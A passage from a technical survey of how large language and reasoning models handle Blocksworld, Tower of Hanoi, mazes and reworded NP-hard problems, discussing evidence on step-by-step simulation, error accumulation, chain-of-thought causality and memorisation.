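Even the interleaved instances appear to have no deadlocks. For N starting towers, the researchers give the minimum as twice the total depth of the deeper targets plus 2N. This fits a goal tower with the shallower targets at the bottom and the deeper ones on top, because each shallower target can go straight to its final place while the solver uncovers the deeper one. If the goals have this order, Gupta and Nau's first two rules would solve them optimally too, and Gemini's longer plans would mean that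 it doesn't reliably follow even this simple procedure when it has to switch between towers.

### A hard limit or a single mistake

In the Grand Challenge series, Gemini's success dropped sharply at about 500 actions. The researchers suggest that the model reaches a fixed computational limit at that point. On some of the largest instances, it stopped far too early, for example after 16 actions when the shortest plan had 1,614.

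Other failures look more like small mistakes. In the Grand Challenge and High Towers series, at least 15 of Gemini's invalid plans had the right number of actions. A single wrong block name can invalidate a plan of 500 actions. If the model made independent mistakes in one action out of 500 on average, only about 37 per cent of its 500-action plans would be valid, even if it always used the right method.

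To check that Gemini wasn't relying on familiar wording, the researchers also restated each instance as an abstract graph. Blocks became nodes, the table became a root node, and the hand became a transfer node with room for one other node. In this form, Gemini found shortest plans for 14 of the 33 Grand Challenge instances. It failed on the smallest instance, which it had solved as Blocksworld, but solved the largest, a problem needing 1,284 actions that it had failed on as Blocksworld.

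The researchers see these differences as a sign that the two versions may involve partly separate ways of reasoning. Chance is a simpler explanation, because if long plans often contain a random mistake, two attempts at the same instance will often have different outcomes. Repeated runs of each version would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

### Step-by-step simulation

The DeepMind researchers consider two explanations for Gemini's success. The first is that the model simulates the solution step by step in its chain of thought, using the text as working memory. Their evidence comes from that text and its length, because they did not examine the model's activations.

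For the smallest Grand Challenge instance, the goal was to put block b3 on block b16. In the reasoning that Google's interface displayed, the model listed the seven blocks above b3 and the three above b16. It then planned to clear both and stack b3 on b16, which takes 2 × 10 + 2 = 22 actions, the minimum. The interface shows only a summary of the reasoning, so we can't tell whether the model considered other plans or how it found each block.

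Across all the series, successful solutions used about 47 reasoning tokens per action of the shortest plan. This steady ratio is evidence against a search that tries many alternatives, which would probably need more tokens per action on larger instances. But any method that writes out the plan a few times, including a fixed routine, would also produce a steady ratio. The researchers distinguish simulation, which keeps track of which blocks are free at each step, from "scripting", which writes a standard sequence such as "unstack everything". They acknowledge that they can't rule out that the model is repeating a learned pattern.

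A better test would use instances with many overlapping deadlocks, where a standard digging routine doesn't find the shortest plan. It would compare them with deadlock-free instances that have the same number of blocks and equally long shortest plans. If Gemini did equally well on both, it would have to be doing more than clearing towers one by one.

### A geometric map of the towers

The second explanation is that the model arranges the blocks in an internal map, with blocks from the same tower close together. The idea comes from *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025), a study of path-star graphs, in which several separate paths of equal length lead outwards from a central root. Blocksworld has a similar shape, with the table as the root and the towers as the paths, although the towers can differ in height.

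The network is given the last point of a path and has to write the whole path from the root. The first step is the hardest, because the root has many neighbours and only one leads to the right end point. After that, each point has only one successor. To find the first step, the network could follow the path backwards from the end, but this may take ten successive lookups before it writes anything.

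Noroozizadeh and colleagues distinguish two ways to store the graph in a network's weights. If Φ(u) is the vector for point u, the score for a link between points u and v is

associative memory: Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

geometric memory: Φ(u) · Φ(v)

In an associative memory, the vectors can be arbitrary, and the matrix W lists which points are neighbours. In a geometric memory, the vectors reflect the shape of the graph. Suppose all the points on one path have vectors near (1, 0) and those on another have vectors near (0, 1). If the first points of the two paths are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), an end point at (0.9, 0.1) has a dot product of 0.9 with the first point of its own path and 0.1 with that of the other. One comparison of these dot products is enough to choose the right path.

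The researchers trained transformers on the individual links of one fixed graph and on complete paths to some of its end points. The networks could then find the first step towards end points whose paths they had never seen, with up to 100 per cent accuracy, on graphs of up to 50,000 points. The vectors for the first and last points of a path were closer together than the vectors for first and last points from different paths. This pattern appeared even in networks trained only on individual links.

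These results give little direct support to a geometric explanation of Gemini's plans. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found the geometry in graphs that networks had memorised during training, but Gemini receives a new set of towers in each prompt. When researchers put a new path-star graph in each prompt, transformers trained to predict the next token failed even on tiny graphs. Noroozizadeh and colleagues warn against applying findings from one setting to the other.

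The DeepMind researchers mention this limitation, but wonder how else Gemini could find the right blocks in a shuffled list without scanning all of it. Ordinary attention could find them, because it can compare a query such as "what is on b34?" with every line of the prompt in a single step. The chain of thought then lets the model repeat the lookup for each block in the tower. The path-star networks that failed, by contrast, had to choose the first step without writing any intermediate reasoning. The researchers conclude that their evidence strongly supports step-by-step simulation, and that only the model's activations could show whether a geometric map also helps.

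In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) examined the activations of QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model, on four-block Blocksworld puzzles in which unrelated words replaced the names of the actions. As the model reasoned, its vectors for the same action under different names became more similar, until about 7,000 tokens into the text. When the researchers added these later vectors to the model's activations early in its reasoning, accuracy rose by up to 10 percentage points, although the average gain was smaller.

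Adding random vectors in early layers also helped, perhaps because it weakened the misleading meanings of the words. From layer 20 onwards, the refined vectors helped more than random ones. QwQ's base model, which lacks the reasoning training, developed similar vectors when it read the same text, so this ability is not specific to reasoning models.

Kharlapenko and colleagues studied how the model represents actions and relations, but not which blocks it groups into a tower. A similar experiment could test the geometric explanation. Researchers could check whether blocks from the same tower have similar vectors after the model has read the prompt, then shift the vector of one target block towards those of blocks in another tower. If the model uses these vectors to locate blocks, it should start unstacking the wrong tower.

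## The Tower of Hanoi: whether written reasoning produces the answer

The standard Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes many moves, but a simple rule gives each one, so it is not NP-hard in the usual sense. It is relevant because researchers have intervened inside large reasoning models while the models solved a version of it. R1's written search on 3-SAT and Gemini's long Blocksworld plans did not settle whether the written steps caused the answers. The steps may only have accompanied the answers, as language models' mistaken accounts of their own arithmetic do.

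### A simple rule and a long solution

The puzzle has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, which all start on one peg with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move them to another peg one at a time, taking only the top disk of a peg and never putting a disk on a smaller one. Before the largest disk can move, the other n − 1 disks must all be on the spare peg, and afterwards they have to move again to join it. The shortest solution therefore has 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

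Finding these moves requires no search. If we number the disks from 1, starting with the smallest, and write the move number in binary, the position of the rightmost 1, counting from the right, is the number of the disk to move. Move 6, for example, is 110 in binary, so disk 2 moves. The smallest disk always goes around the pegs in the same direction, and any other disk has only one legal destination when it moves.

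### Editing the model's checks

*How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems*, presented at ICML in 2026, tested the open reasoning models gpt-oss 20b and gpt-oss 120b on a task adapted from the Tower of Hanoi. With high reasoning effort, both models reached about 95 per cent accuracy. The researchers identified six dominant patterns in the chains of thought, including spotting an analogy, human-like strategic problem-solving and systematic search. So models may solve even a puzzle with a simple rule in more than one way.

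In the strategic episodes, the models often checked their own work. For example, if disk 1 is on peg C and a model considers moving disk 2 there, a correct check would show that the move is illegal because disk 1 is smaller. To test whether these checks mattered, the researchers corrupted correct checks and fixed mistaken ones. They conclude that self-verification causally affects the accuracy of the final solution, but the abstract doesn't give the size of the effect.

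Correcting a false statement is more informative than inserting one. An inserted false statement could lower accuracy merely by making the text unlike anything the model normally writes. If a correction raises accuracy, the model has probably used its content. This would not show that the model's own checks are usually right, because the researchers supplied the correct result.

### Experts that start a check

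Both gpt-oss models are mixture-of-experts transformers, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*. Each mixture-of-experts layer has several smaller networks, called experts, in place of a single MLP. A router scores the experts for every token, and only the highest-scoring experts process that token.

The researchers used causal mediation analysis to find the experts that influence verification. This method measures how much of an effect passes through a particular component. For example, we could compare a run in which the model is about to check a move with a similar run in which it isn't. If Y is the probability that the next words begin a check, then

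total effect = Y(checking run) − Y(other run)

indirect effect through an expert = Y(other run with the expert's output from the checking run) − Y(other run)

Suppose Y is 0.7 in the checking run and 0.1 in the other, and inserting one expert's output into the second run raises Y there to 0.4. The indirect effect is then 0.3, half of the total effect of 0.6. Inserting the output this way is ordinary activation patching, and comparing the indirect effect with the total effect shows how much of the difference that expert could account for. The effects of several experts may not add up to the total, because experts can interact.

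In the gpt-oss models, a small set of experts strongly affected verification, and the researchers could induce verification by combining these experts' outputs. However, a model that starts a check may still get it wrong. *RouteVerify* (Du, Rossi and Hu, 2026) studied the ability to check correctly in nine mixture-of-experts models, including both gpt-oss models. It used 290 pairs of solutions to reasoning problems, in which one solution was correct and the other contained its first error at the step under examination. The model had to judge whether that step was correct. While the model read one solution, Du and colleagues replaced its router scores with those from another solution.

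Replacing the scores in every layer changed the judgement in all nine models more than random changes of the same size did. This could happen even if the scores carried no information about correctness. Suppose a model's preference for "incorrect" is −2 for the correct step and +2 for the wrong one. A replacement that pushes both values to 0 moves each towards the other. Du and colleagues therefore kept the text fixed and compared replacement scores taken from a correct step with those taken from a wrong one. Which step the scores came from made a clear difference in only one of the nine models.

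The same comparison did show a difference in eight models when the researchers replaced the residual stream at one layer, and in five when they replaced the experts' combined output. The Hanoi researchers also worked with expert outputs, so their experts might carry some information about the result of a check, but inducing a check shows only that the experts can start one.

More checking does not always help either. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), researchers added "Wait, let me verify each step..." to a finished chain of thought and let the model continue, on 40 questions per benchmark. Qwen 3.5 9B improved from 10 to 62.5 per cent on a set of difficult science questions, while Llama 3.1 8B fell from 87.5 to 65 per cent on a logic test. The science questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25 per cent. Qwen started below that, so part of its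 improvement may come from a second chance to give a usable answer.

### Models trained on the wrong traces

The strongest evidence that written reasoning need not make sense comes from mazes. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training text contained a maze, a record of the search algorithm A* exploring it, and the resulting path. They then made a second training set by shuffling the records, so that every maze kept its correct path but came with the search record of a different maze.

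They did this for mazes without loops and mazes with randomly placed walls. The table shows how often the models found a valid path in new mazes of the same kind and in caves carved by a random walk.

| Training mazes | Search records in training | Same kind of maze | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Without loops | Shuffled | 83.3% | 11.7% |
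| Random walls | Correct | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Random walls | Shuffled | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on shuffled records did at least as well as the others in all four comparisons, although they never wrote a valid search record before a correct path. Even the models trained on correct records sometimes wrote an invalid record and then a correct path. Further training that rewarded only correct paths made this more common. This training raised the accuracy of the random-wall model from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, while the share of its correct paths that came after a valid record fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent.

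The length of the record was also a poor guide to the difficulty of the maze. A model trained on loop-free mazes solved only five of 100 grids with no walls in the way, and it often kept writing until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens. The researchers conclude that intermediate text can help without having a meaning that people can interpret, though they do not claim that it never has one.

### How both results can hold

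In the maze study, the shuffled records contained no information about the maze being solved, so training did not reward the models for using the records to find the path. The gpt-oss models, however, wrote about the puzzle they were solving. One network may depend on meaningful text even if another does not.

Another of the maze experiments supports this explanation. When Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled only some of the records, accuracy fell at first, then rose as the shuffled share increased, until it matched or exceeded that of the model trained on correct records. If the models had always ignored the content, a few wrong records should have done little harm. They may have used the content while it was mostly reliable and stopped using it once it was not. Valmeekam and colleagues instead conclude that consistency matters more than meaning. Replacing a search record while a trained model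 is running could test these explanations, since the model's path should change if it uses the content.

Irrelevant text can help because each written token adds a position where the network can store intermediate results about the maze. Later positions can read these results through attention, whatever the token is. The added positions give the network more room for parallel work but don't remove the limit on depth. He and colleagues proved that only the content of the chain can do that. The path is a written list of moves, so the maze models could still work step by step while writing their answers. Training on search records may also have taught them how mazes work.

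Other studies found that content matters in ordinary chains of thought. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) argues that their length does not. A fair test of this has to vary a chain's length but keep the same facts, operations and intermediate values. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) changed the hidden state at single steps of written solutions to school mathematics problems. The effects passed mainly from one step to the next, as we would expect if each step builds on the one before.

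But not every part of a chain of thought has to contribute to the answer. According to *The Termination Circuit*, a post on the forum LessWrong, on the school mathematics problems that Qwen3-1.7B solves, its answer is usually fixed about halfway through the chain. The first half could therefore produce the answer even if the second half has no influence on it.

### Patching the chain into a direct answer

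A chain of thought can also end in a wrong answer even when the network's internal state contains what it needs for the right one. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, ran LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B twice on each question, once with a chain of thought and once with an instruction to answer directly. They patched the hidden state from each token of the chain into the direct run, at the last position before the answer. About 17 per cent of the states made LLaMA answer correctly, and 28 per cent made Qwen do so.

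For each question, the researchers averaged the states that worked, c⁺, and those that failed, c⁻. They then rotated the hidden state of the direct run towards

d = c⁺ − 0.5 · c⁻

without changing its length. In one arithmetic question with the answer 48, LLaMA answered −40 directly and 80 after a chain of thought. After the rotation, it wrote four short lines and answered 48. The table gives the average accuracy over 25 tasks, which did not include the Tower of Hanoi.

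| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Direct answer after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 46% | 69% | 85% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 52% | 77% | 86% |

After the rotation, the models wrote about 19 tokens per question, compared with about 200 to 250 for a chain of thought. But the researchers still needed the chain to build the direction, and they needed the correct answer to decide which states had worked. When they averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, the improvement disappeared.

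Choosing states by their success also makes the high scores less surprising. For a yes-or-no question, a state might succeed by pushing the model towards "yes", in which case it would contain the answer instead of a way to find it. This is less likely for arithmetic, where a random push would rarely produce the right number. The experiment is better evidence that the text and the hidden states can disagree than that models can reason without the text.

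### Why accuracy collapses on long puzzles

If a model's written steps produce its answer, a single mistake can ruin a long solution. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper from Apple, reported that reasoning models fail on puzzles beyond a certain size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but models began to fail at about eight disks, which require 255 moves. They failed at similar points even when the prompt contained the algorithm. The researchers considered this a limitation in following logical steps.

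One objection is that the models ran out of tokens. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes an estimate that token use grows roughly as the square of the number of moves, because the model repeats the full sequence at each step. If a move takes ten tokens, writing the eight-disk solution once takes 2,550 tokens, but repeating the sequence so far after every move takes about 326,000. The strength of the objection depends on whether the models repeat the sequence this way.

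Another explanation is that small errors accumulate, as they may have done in Gemini's Blocksworld plans. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it solves the whole puzzle with probability

p^(2^n − 1)

The table shows the result for a model that gets 99.9 per cent of its moves right.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
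| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

The collapse looks abrupt, even though the model is equally reliable at every move, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, give the same formula. They tested six reasoning models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine types of puzzle and found sharp drops in accuracy. They attribute these drops to brittle heuristics, expecting real algorithmic reasoning to get worse gradually. Under their own formula, however, accuracy would also drop sharply for a model that follows the right algorithm with occasional slips.

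Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that independent errors do not fit the data well. In their model, attention gives slightly wrong weights to irrelevant tokens, and the same faulty weights affect every step. The errors therefore tend to add up instead of cancelling out. The model writes a wrong token once the total error exceeds a threshold τ. If the error can point in q directions and its typical size in each is σ times the task length c, then

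accuracy = probability that E1² + ... + Eq² < τ²

where each E is a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation σc. With q = 2, this simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r · c²))

where r = 2σ²/τ² measures the noise. If r is 0.00001, accuracy is almost 100 per cent for 100 moves, 92 per cent for 200, 46 per cent for 400 and 14 per cent for 800. The model can therefore seem completely reliable on short puzzles and fail on most puzzles a few times longer.

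To test this, Raju and Netrapalli asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 for the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle. They labelled the disks in random order, so that the models couldn't copy a memorised solution, and included the binary rule in the prompt. Accuracy still fell sharply as c increased, following the predicted curve. The formula also fitted the results for most of their other tasks, but it didn't fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all. When the prompt made that model follow one specific algorithm, the formula fitted again. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model otherwise uses different methods for numbers of different lengths.

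The good fit doesn't prove that attention causes the errors. The researchers adjusted r and q for each model and task, and did not look at the models' activations. A version in which errors partly cancel fitted about equally well. A change to the prompt gives more direct support. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better at multiplication when it had to label every digit with its place value than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. The labels should help attention find the right digit. However, *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* found that errors in longer chains concentrate at a few critical kinds of token. A model may therefore have trouble with particular operations instead of a uniform level of noise.

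Some failures don't look like an accumulation of random errors. The researchers at Apple found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write 31 correct Hanoi moves but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. *BeyondBench* (2025) tested Qwen3-4B, running without a reasoning phase, on a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 127 moves. The model made its first mistake at move 23, continued with invalid moves, and reported at move 63 that it had finished. The six-disk puzzle takes exactly 63 moves, so the model may have been following a memorised pattern for six disks.

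Checking could greatly help a model that has learned the rule and makes only occasional mistakes. If the model in the table corrected nine out of ten wrong moves, its chance of solving the ten-disk puzzle would rise from 36 to about 90 per cent.

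## Reworded problems: testing for memorised patterns

A language model can rely on memory even when it has never seen the instance. It may have stored a link from a familiar wording to a method, which could be a heuristic or an exact algorithm. For example, it may have learned from many textbooks to colour the best-connected nodes first when asked to "colour the nodes of this graph", or to build an implication graph when clauses have two literals. This is the strongest form of the memorisation view, and the counting argument against looking up whole formulas doesn't rule it out.

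If the link depends on the wording, rewording the problem should break it. Researchers test this by changing a problem's names, story or presentation while keeping its mathematics fixed, as with the Blocksworld instances restated as graphs. Suppose a graph has four points, with connections between 1 and 3, 1 and 4, and 2 and 4, and the task is to use as few colours as possible while giving connected points different colours. A reworded version could describe a teacher who wants to split four students into as few groups as possible without putting friends together, where the same pairs are friends. In both versions, the solution puts 1 and 2 together and 3 and 4 together.

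### One instance in several wordings

This example comes from *A Knapsack by Any Other Name*, by Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller (2025). They generated small random instances of graph colouring, the travelling salesman problem and the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. They worded each instance in textbook terms and as three everyday stories, such as planning a day of sightseeing or seating diplomats around a table.

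They also inverted the rules and adjusted the instances so that the best answer stayed the same. The inverted travelling salesman problem asks for the longest tour, so they replaced each distance d with m − d + s, where m is the greatest distance and s is a small constant. A tour of n cities with original length L then has length n(m + s) − L, so the longest new tour is the shortest old one. In inverted colouring, points without a connection need different colours, so they swapped the connected and unconnected pairs.

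The table shows the percentage of instances that two models solved optimally. GPT-4o either reasoned in writing or wrote a program that passed the constraints to Gurobi, an exact solver.

| Problem | Method | Textbook | Everyday stories | Inverted textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring | GPT-4o, in writing | 60 | 55 | 1 |
| Colouring | GPT-4o, with solver | 56 | 12 | 15 |
| Colouring | DeepSeek R1, in writing | 100 | 97 | 38 |
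| Knapsack | GPT-4o, in writing | 50 | 48 | 45 |
| Knapsack | GPT-4o, with solver | 89 | 82 | 89 |
| Knapsack | DeepSeek R1, in writing | 63 | 62 | 67 |
| Travelling salesman | GPT-4o, in writing | 37 | 28 | 28 |
| Travelling salesman | GPT-4o, with solver | 86 | 49 | 75 |
| Travelling salesman | DeepSeek R1, in writing | 35 | 23 | 28 |

Duchnowski and colleagues conclude that language models still depend heavily on what they saw in training. The results with everyday stories support this only modestly. The stories lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 2 to 9 percentage points when it reasoned in writing, and they lowered R1's accuracy by much only on the travelling salesman problem. Accuracy fell more on inverted colouring and when GPT-4o had to turn the stories into a program.

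### Lost recall, harder translation or a harder instance

A model may score lower on a reworded problem because it no longer recalls the right method, because the new text is harder to translate into formal terms, or because the new instance is harder to solve.

The everyday stories don't make an instance harder, because they keep the same graph, items or distances. Inversion might, because two instances can have matching best answers without being equally hard for a heuristic. For example, a knapsack holds a weight of 10, and the items have weights 6, 5 and 4 and values 9, 7 and 4. A greedy rule that takes the items with the most value per unit of weight picks the first and third, which is the best choice. The inverted task is to select items with a total weight of at least 5 and the lowest possible value. The best answer is the second item alone, but a greedy rule that starts with the least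 value per unit of weight picks the third item, which is too light on its own, and then adds the second.

In inverted colouring, the prompt lists the connected pairs but the rule applies to the pairs it doesn't list, so the model also has to work those out. A large drop in performance on this version could therefore come from the extra step rather than from a failure to recall memorised patterns.

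The solver condition tests only translation, because Gurobi does the searching however the problem is worded. With the solver, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 44 percentage points on the colouring stories and 37 on the travelling salesman stories, so these losses must come from writing the program or reporting its output. Translation also became harder as the problems grew. On textbook colouring problems with 12 and 15 points, GPT-4o solved fewer than 5 per cent of instances even with the solver.

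To test recall, the researchers added a sentence to each prompt naming the textbook problem it resembled. The gap between the wordings persisted in most conditions. R1 often recognised the problem without this help, mentioning some form of the textbook name on 69 per cent of the inverted textbook instances, often while noting that the task was different. These results count against the idea that a new wording merely hides the name of the problem. A model might know which method applies but still need the familiar format to carry it out.

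GPT-4o was probably not just overlooking the changed rule and solving the textbook problem. Only 10 per cent of its wrong written answers to inverted instances would have been optimal under the textbook rule. If it had always made that mistake, we would expect a share closer to half, since that was roughly its accuracy on the textbook versions.

GPT-4o's written accuracy on the textbook versions also fell on instances that a greedy heuristic fails to solve, from 60 to 25 per cent for colouring, from 50 to 15 for the knapsack problem, and from 37 to 21 for the travelling salesman problem. The wording was just as familiar, so weaker recall can't explain the drop. The drop suggests that familiar wording often leads the model to use a greedy method, in which case memorisation and a learned heuristic are both part of the explanation.

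R1's failures looked different. In 93 of the 100 written failures that the researchers reviewed, R1 reached the token limit before settling on an answer. It tended to generate many candidate solutions and check them repeatedly, which looks more like an inefficient search than a recalled method.

### Looking for contamination

Training data is contaminated when it contains material from a test. For NP-hard problems, that material may be a problem description and a standard way to formalise it, even if every test instance is new. Pellegrino and Mauro (2025), in *When Words Change the Model*, tested GPT-4, Claude 4 and DeepSeek R1 for this kind of contamination. They gave each model the first half of ten problem descriptions from CSPLib, a public collection of constraint problems, and asked it to complete them. GPT-4 closely matched the second half for four problems, Claude 4 for five and R1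 for six.

A match makes it likely that the model saw the description in training, but a generic ending can also match by chance. The researchers suspect that this happened with one of R1's six matches. The lack of a match is equally inconclusive, because the model may have seen the problem on a page that worded it differently.

The models then had to formalise these problems and Sudoku in MiniZinc, a language for stating constraints. Claude 4 modelled all 11 original descriptions correctly. When the researchers changed the story, the best score fell to 8 out of 11, and when they also added distracting sentences, it fell to 5.

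Turning Sudoku into a puzzle about placing queens in different clothes on a chessboard had no effect. But all three models failed when the researchers turned a problem about scheduling car production into one about assembling knapsacks. The factory needs a certain number of each type, but the models wrote a single total for all types. None had made this mistake with cars, even though the two descriptions of this requirement are very similar. Pellegrino and Mauro therefore suggest that the models already knew the car problem.

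The effect of the distracting sentences is harder to interpret. In one, the queens had to be placed to "maximise" the number of garments on the board, and the models treated the puzzle as an optimisation problem. They may have missed the puzzle's structure or simply followed the new wording.

If performance dropped because the models could no longer recall the problems, the drops should be largest on the problems whose descriptions a model could complete. Ten problems are too few to test this with any confidence.

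### Easy problems and their hard twins

*Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark that changes both the wording and the underlying problem. It pairs 12 NP-complete problems with versions in P that differ in one structural detail. The table gives the average scores of 12 models after rewriting.

| Task | Version in P | NP-complete version | Score, P | Score, NP-complete |
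|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour the points of a graph | 2 colours | 3 colours | 74.7% | 40.0% |
| Satisfiability | 2-SAT | 3-SAT | 70.8% | 45.5% |
| Match items | In pairs | In triples | 69.6% | 64.4% |
| Find points that are all connected, or all unconnected | Overlapping intervals | Any graph | 84.3% | 51.3% |
| Connect points at the lowest cost | All points | Selected points | 68.3% | 32.8% |
| Schedule jobs on machines | Two machines, same order for every job | Each job has its own order | 73.6% | 28.6% |
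| Cover each element exactly once | Sets of two | Sets of three | 62.2% | 21.0% |
| Put points in a row with short connections | Trees | Any graph | 45.5% | 20.1% |
| Send whole units through a network | One type of goods | Several types | 54.3% | 33.7% |
| Colour the connections of a graph | Connections only between two groups | Three connections at each point | 26.7% | 24.2% |
| Separate points by cutting connections | Two points | Three or more points | 56.9% | 25.9% |
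| Schedule jobs that depend on each other | One machine | Several machines | 78.6% | 36.8% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each problem to remove familiar wording, leaving out the names of the problem, its complexity class and any algorithm. A reference solver checked the examples in the new text, and a separate model had to solve the rewritten problem to show it was still solvable. Four other models then attempted it. If some succeeded, another model looked for a shortcut they shared, and Gemini rewrote the text to remove that shortcut. This could repeat up to ten times.

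This produced 2,114 problem statements. Three students compared a sample of 480 with the originals and judged 20 unfaithful, and the researchers removed those 20. If the unchecked statements had the same error rate, about 70 of them would also be unfaithful.

Each of the twelve models wrote one Python program per statement, rather than answering individual instances, and the program had to pass every test. The scores therefore depend on whether a model understood the statement, chose a suitable algorithm and coded it correctly, while the Python interpreter did any searching. The models averaged 63.8 per cent on the problems in P and 35.4 per cent on the NP-complete ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 94.4 and 68.4 per cent.

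Even a perfect programmer would find the NP-complete versions harder, so the gap between the averages is not evidence of memorisation. Some of the 3-colouring tests, for example, have about 1,200 points and a hidden solution that Sayeedi and colleagues call infeasible to find by search.

Raising the time limit from 1 to 10 seconds increased the average on the NP-complete problems only from 28.5 to 31.9 per cent. They conclude that most failures come from incorrect or broken programs rather than slow ones. But if each additional element doubles the work, ten times as much time allows for only about three more elements, so slow programs would also gain little.

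The types of failure are more informative. Crashes accounted for 44 per cent of the failed tests on NP-complete problems. Nearly half of the crashes came from malformed or truncated code, and about a quarter from misreading the input format. One program by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used a correct method for connecting selected points, but on a large instance with 120 such points it tried to create a table with 2^120 entries. There was also a mistake in translation, as the program missed a number in the input that the rewritten text mentioned only in prose.

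### The drop after rewriting

A more direct test of recall compares the original statements with their final rewritten versions. With the rewritten versions, average accuracy fell from 86.0 to 56.4 per cent on the problems in P and from 61.4 to 41.9 per cent on the NP-complete ones. Both NP-complete figures are higher than the overall average of 35.4 per cent, so the comparison must cover an easier mix of statements.

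Rewording the problems reduced accuracy by about a third in both classes, 34 per cent for P and 32 per cent for NP-complete. Accuracy fell by more percentage points for P, so Sayeedi and colleagues suggest that part of the original gap between the classes came from familiar phrasing. But the drop may have been larger only because accuracy for P was higher to begin with.

The drop in score varied greatly between problem families. 2-SAT fell by 48.6 points from 94.0 per cent, while 3-SAT fell by only 8.7. This fits the idea that the usual wording helps a model retrieve the special algorithm for 2-SAT. Finding connected or unconnected points among overlapping intervals, which also has a simple special method, fell by 52.3 points from 99.0 per cent. Graph colouring showed the opposite pattern, falling by 15.8 points for two colours and 30.6 for three. Matching in pairs fell by only 7.3 points.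 Among the NP-complete problems, the largest drop was 34.2 points, for putting points in a row, and the smallest was 8.3, for sending several types of goods through a network.

Even for 2-SAT, lost recall may not be the only cause of the drop. If rewording no longer made the four models fail, the system could also search for test inputs that broke the programs that still passed, so these added tests may explain part of the drop. Running the original tests on programs written from both versions of a statement would remove this effect. The misread inputs also show that the rewritten statements were harder to translate.

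### Translating without solving

Duchnowski and colleagues' solver condition tests translation alone only if the model leaves the solving to the solver. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) examined 2,000 attempts by three reasoning models to write programs for scheduling problems, logic puzzles and Blocksworld. In 85 per cent of the attempts, the model tried out or ruled out values in its chain of thought, although the prompt told it to leave this to the program. It often worked out a complete answer before writing any code.

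Most programs then computed the answer again, but 47 of the 1,791 that ran simply printed an answer from the chain of thought. When the answer in the chain of thought was wrong, 32 per cent of the programs that searched independently still found a correct solution.

Amonkar and colleagues replaced the numbers and other values in the problem with placeholders and supplied the real values only when the program ran. This removed 97 per cent of the solving from the chains of thought without lowering accuracy. If researchers used placeholders in both textbook and everyday wordings of a problem, any difference in accuracy between the two wordings would have to come almost entirely from translation.

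A model's familiarity with the programming language can also affect translation. Wang and colleagues had their models write the constraints in MiniZinc instead of Python, using the same solver for both. GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 70 to 52 per cent because more of the MiniZinc programs returned no usable answer. The answers they did return were slightly more likely to be correct than those from the Python programs. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the models' greater familiarity with Python, but MiniZinc also required extra code to convert the output, which may explain part of it.

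### Memorising every instance up to a size

Theorists use the word "memorise" more broadly. In *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities*, Yu, Gao and Zhang (2025) count a set of questions as memorised if a transformer answers every one correctly, by any method. They prove that a transformer with fixed-precision parameters needs at most about N of them to memorise N questions, ignoring smaller factors such as question length. Some sets need that many, and a chain of thought does not reduce the number.

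Other sets need far fewer stored answers because their answers follow a rule. For example, there are about 8 × 10^16 lists of 20 numbers from 0 to 6, too many for any current network to store the sum of each list modulo 7 (where the count returns to 0 after 6). But a network that adds two numbers at a time in its chain of thought needs only 7 × 7 = 49 stored sums, one for each pair of numbers, and a way to work through the list.

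Yu and colleagues also studied arithmetic modulo a prime number, with addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and brackets. For any maximum length, some transformer can solve every expression up to that length with any chosen confidence, with or without a chain of thought. They define confidence as the gap between the two highest logits. However, no single transformer can solve expressions of every length while keeping its confidence above a fixed positive value, even with unlimited precision and a chain of thought that simplifies the expression step by step.

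One plausible reason is that attention spreads over more tokens as the input grows, so changing a single digit has less effect on the logits. The proofs leave out layer normalisation, which rescales activations in real transformers and might amplify these small differences. The negative result therefore may not apply to every practical design.

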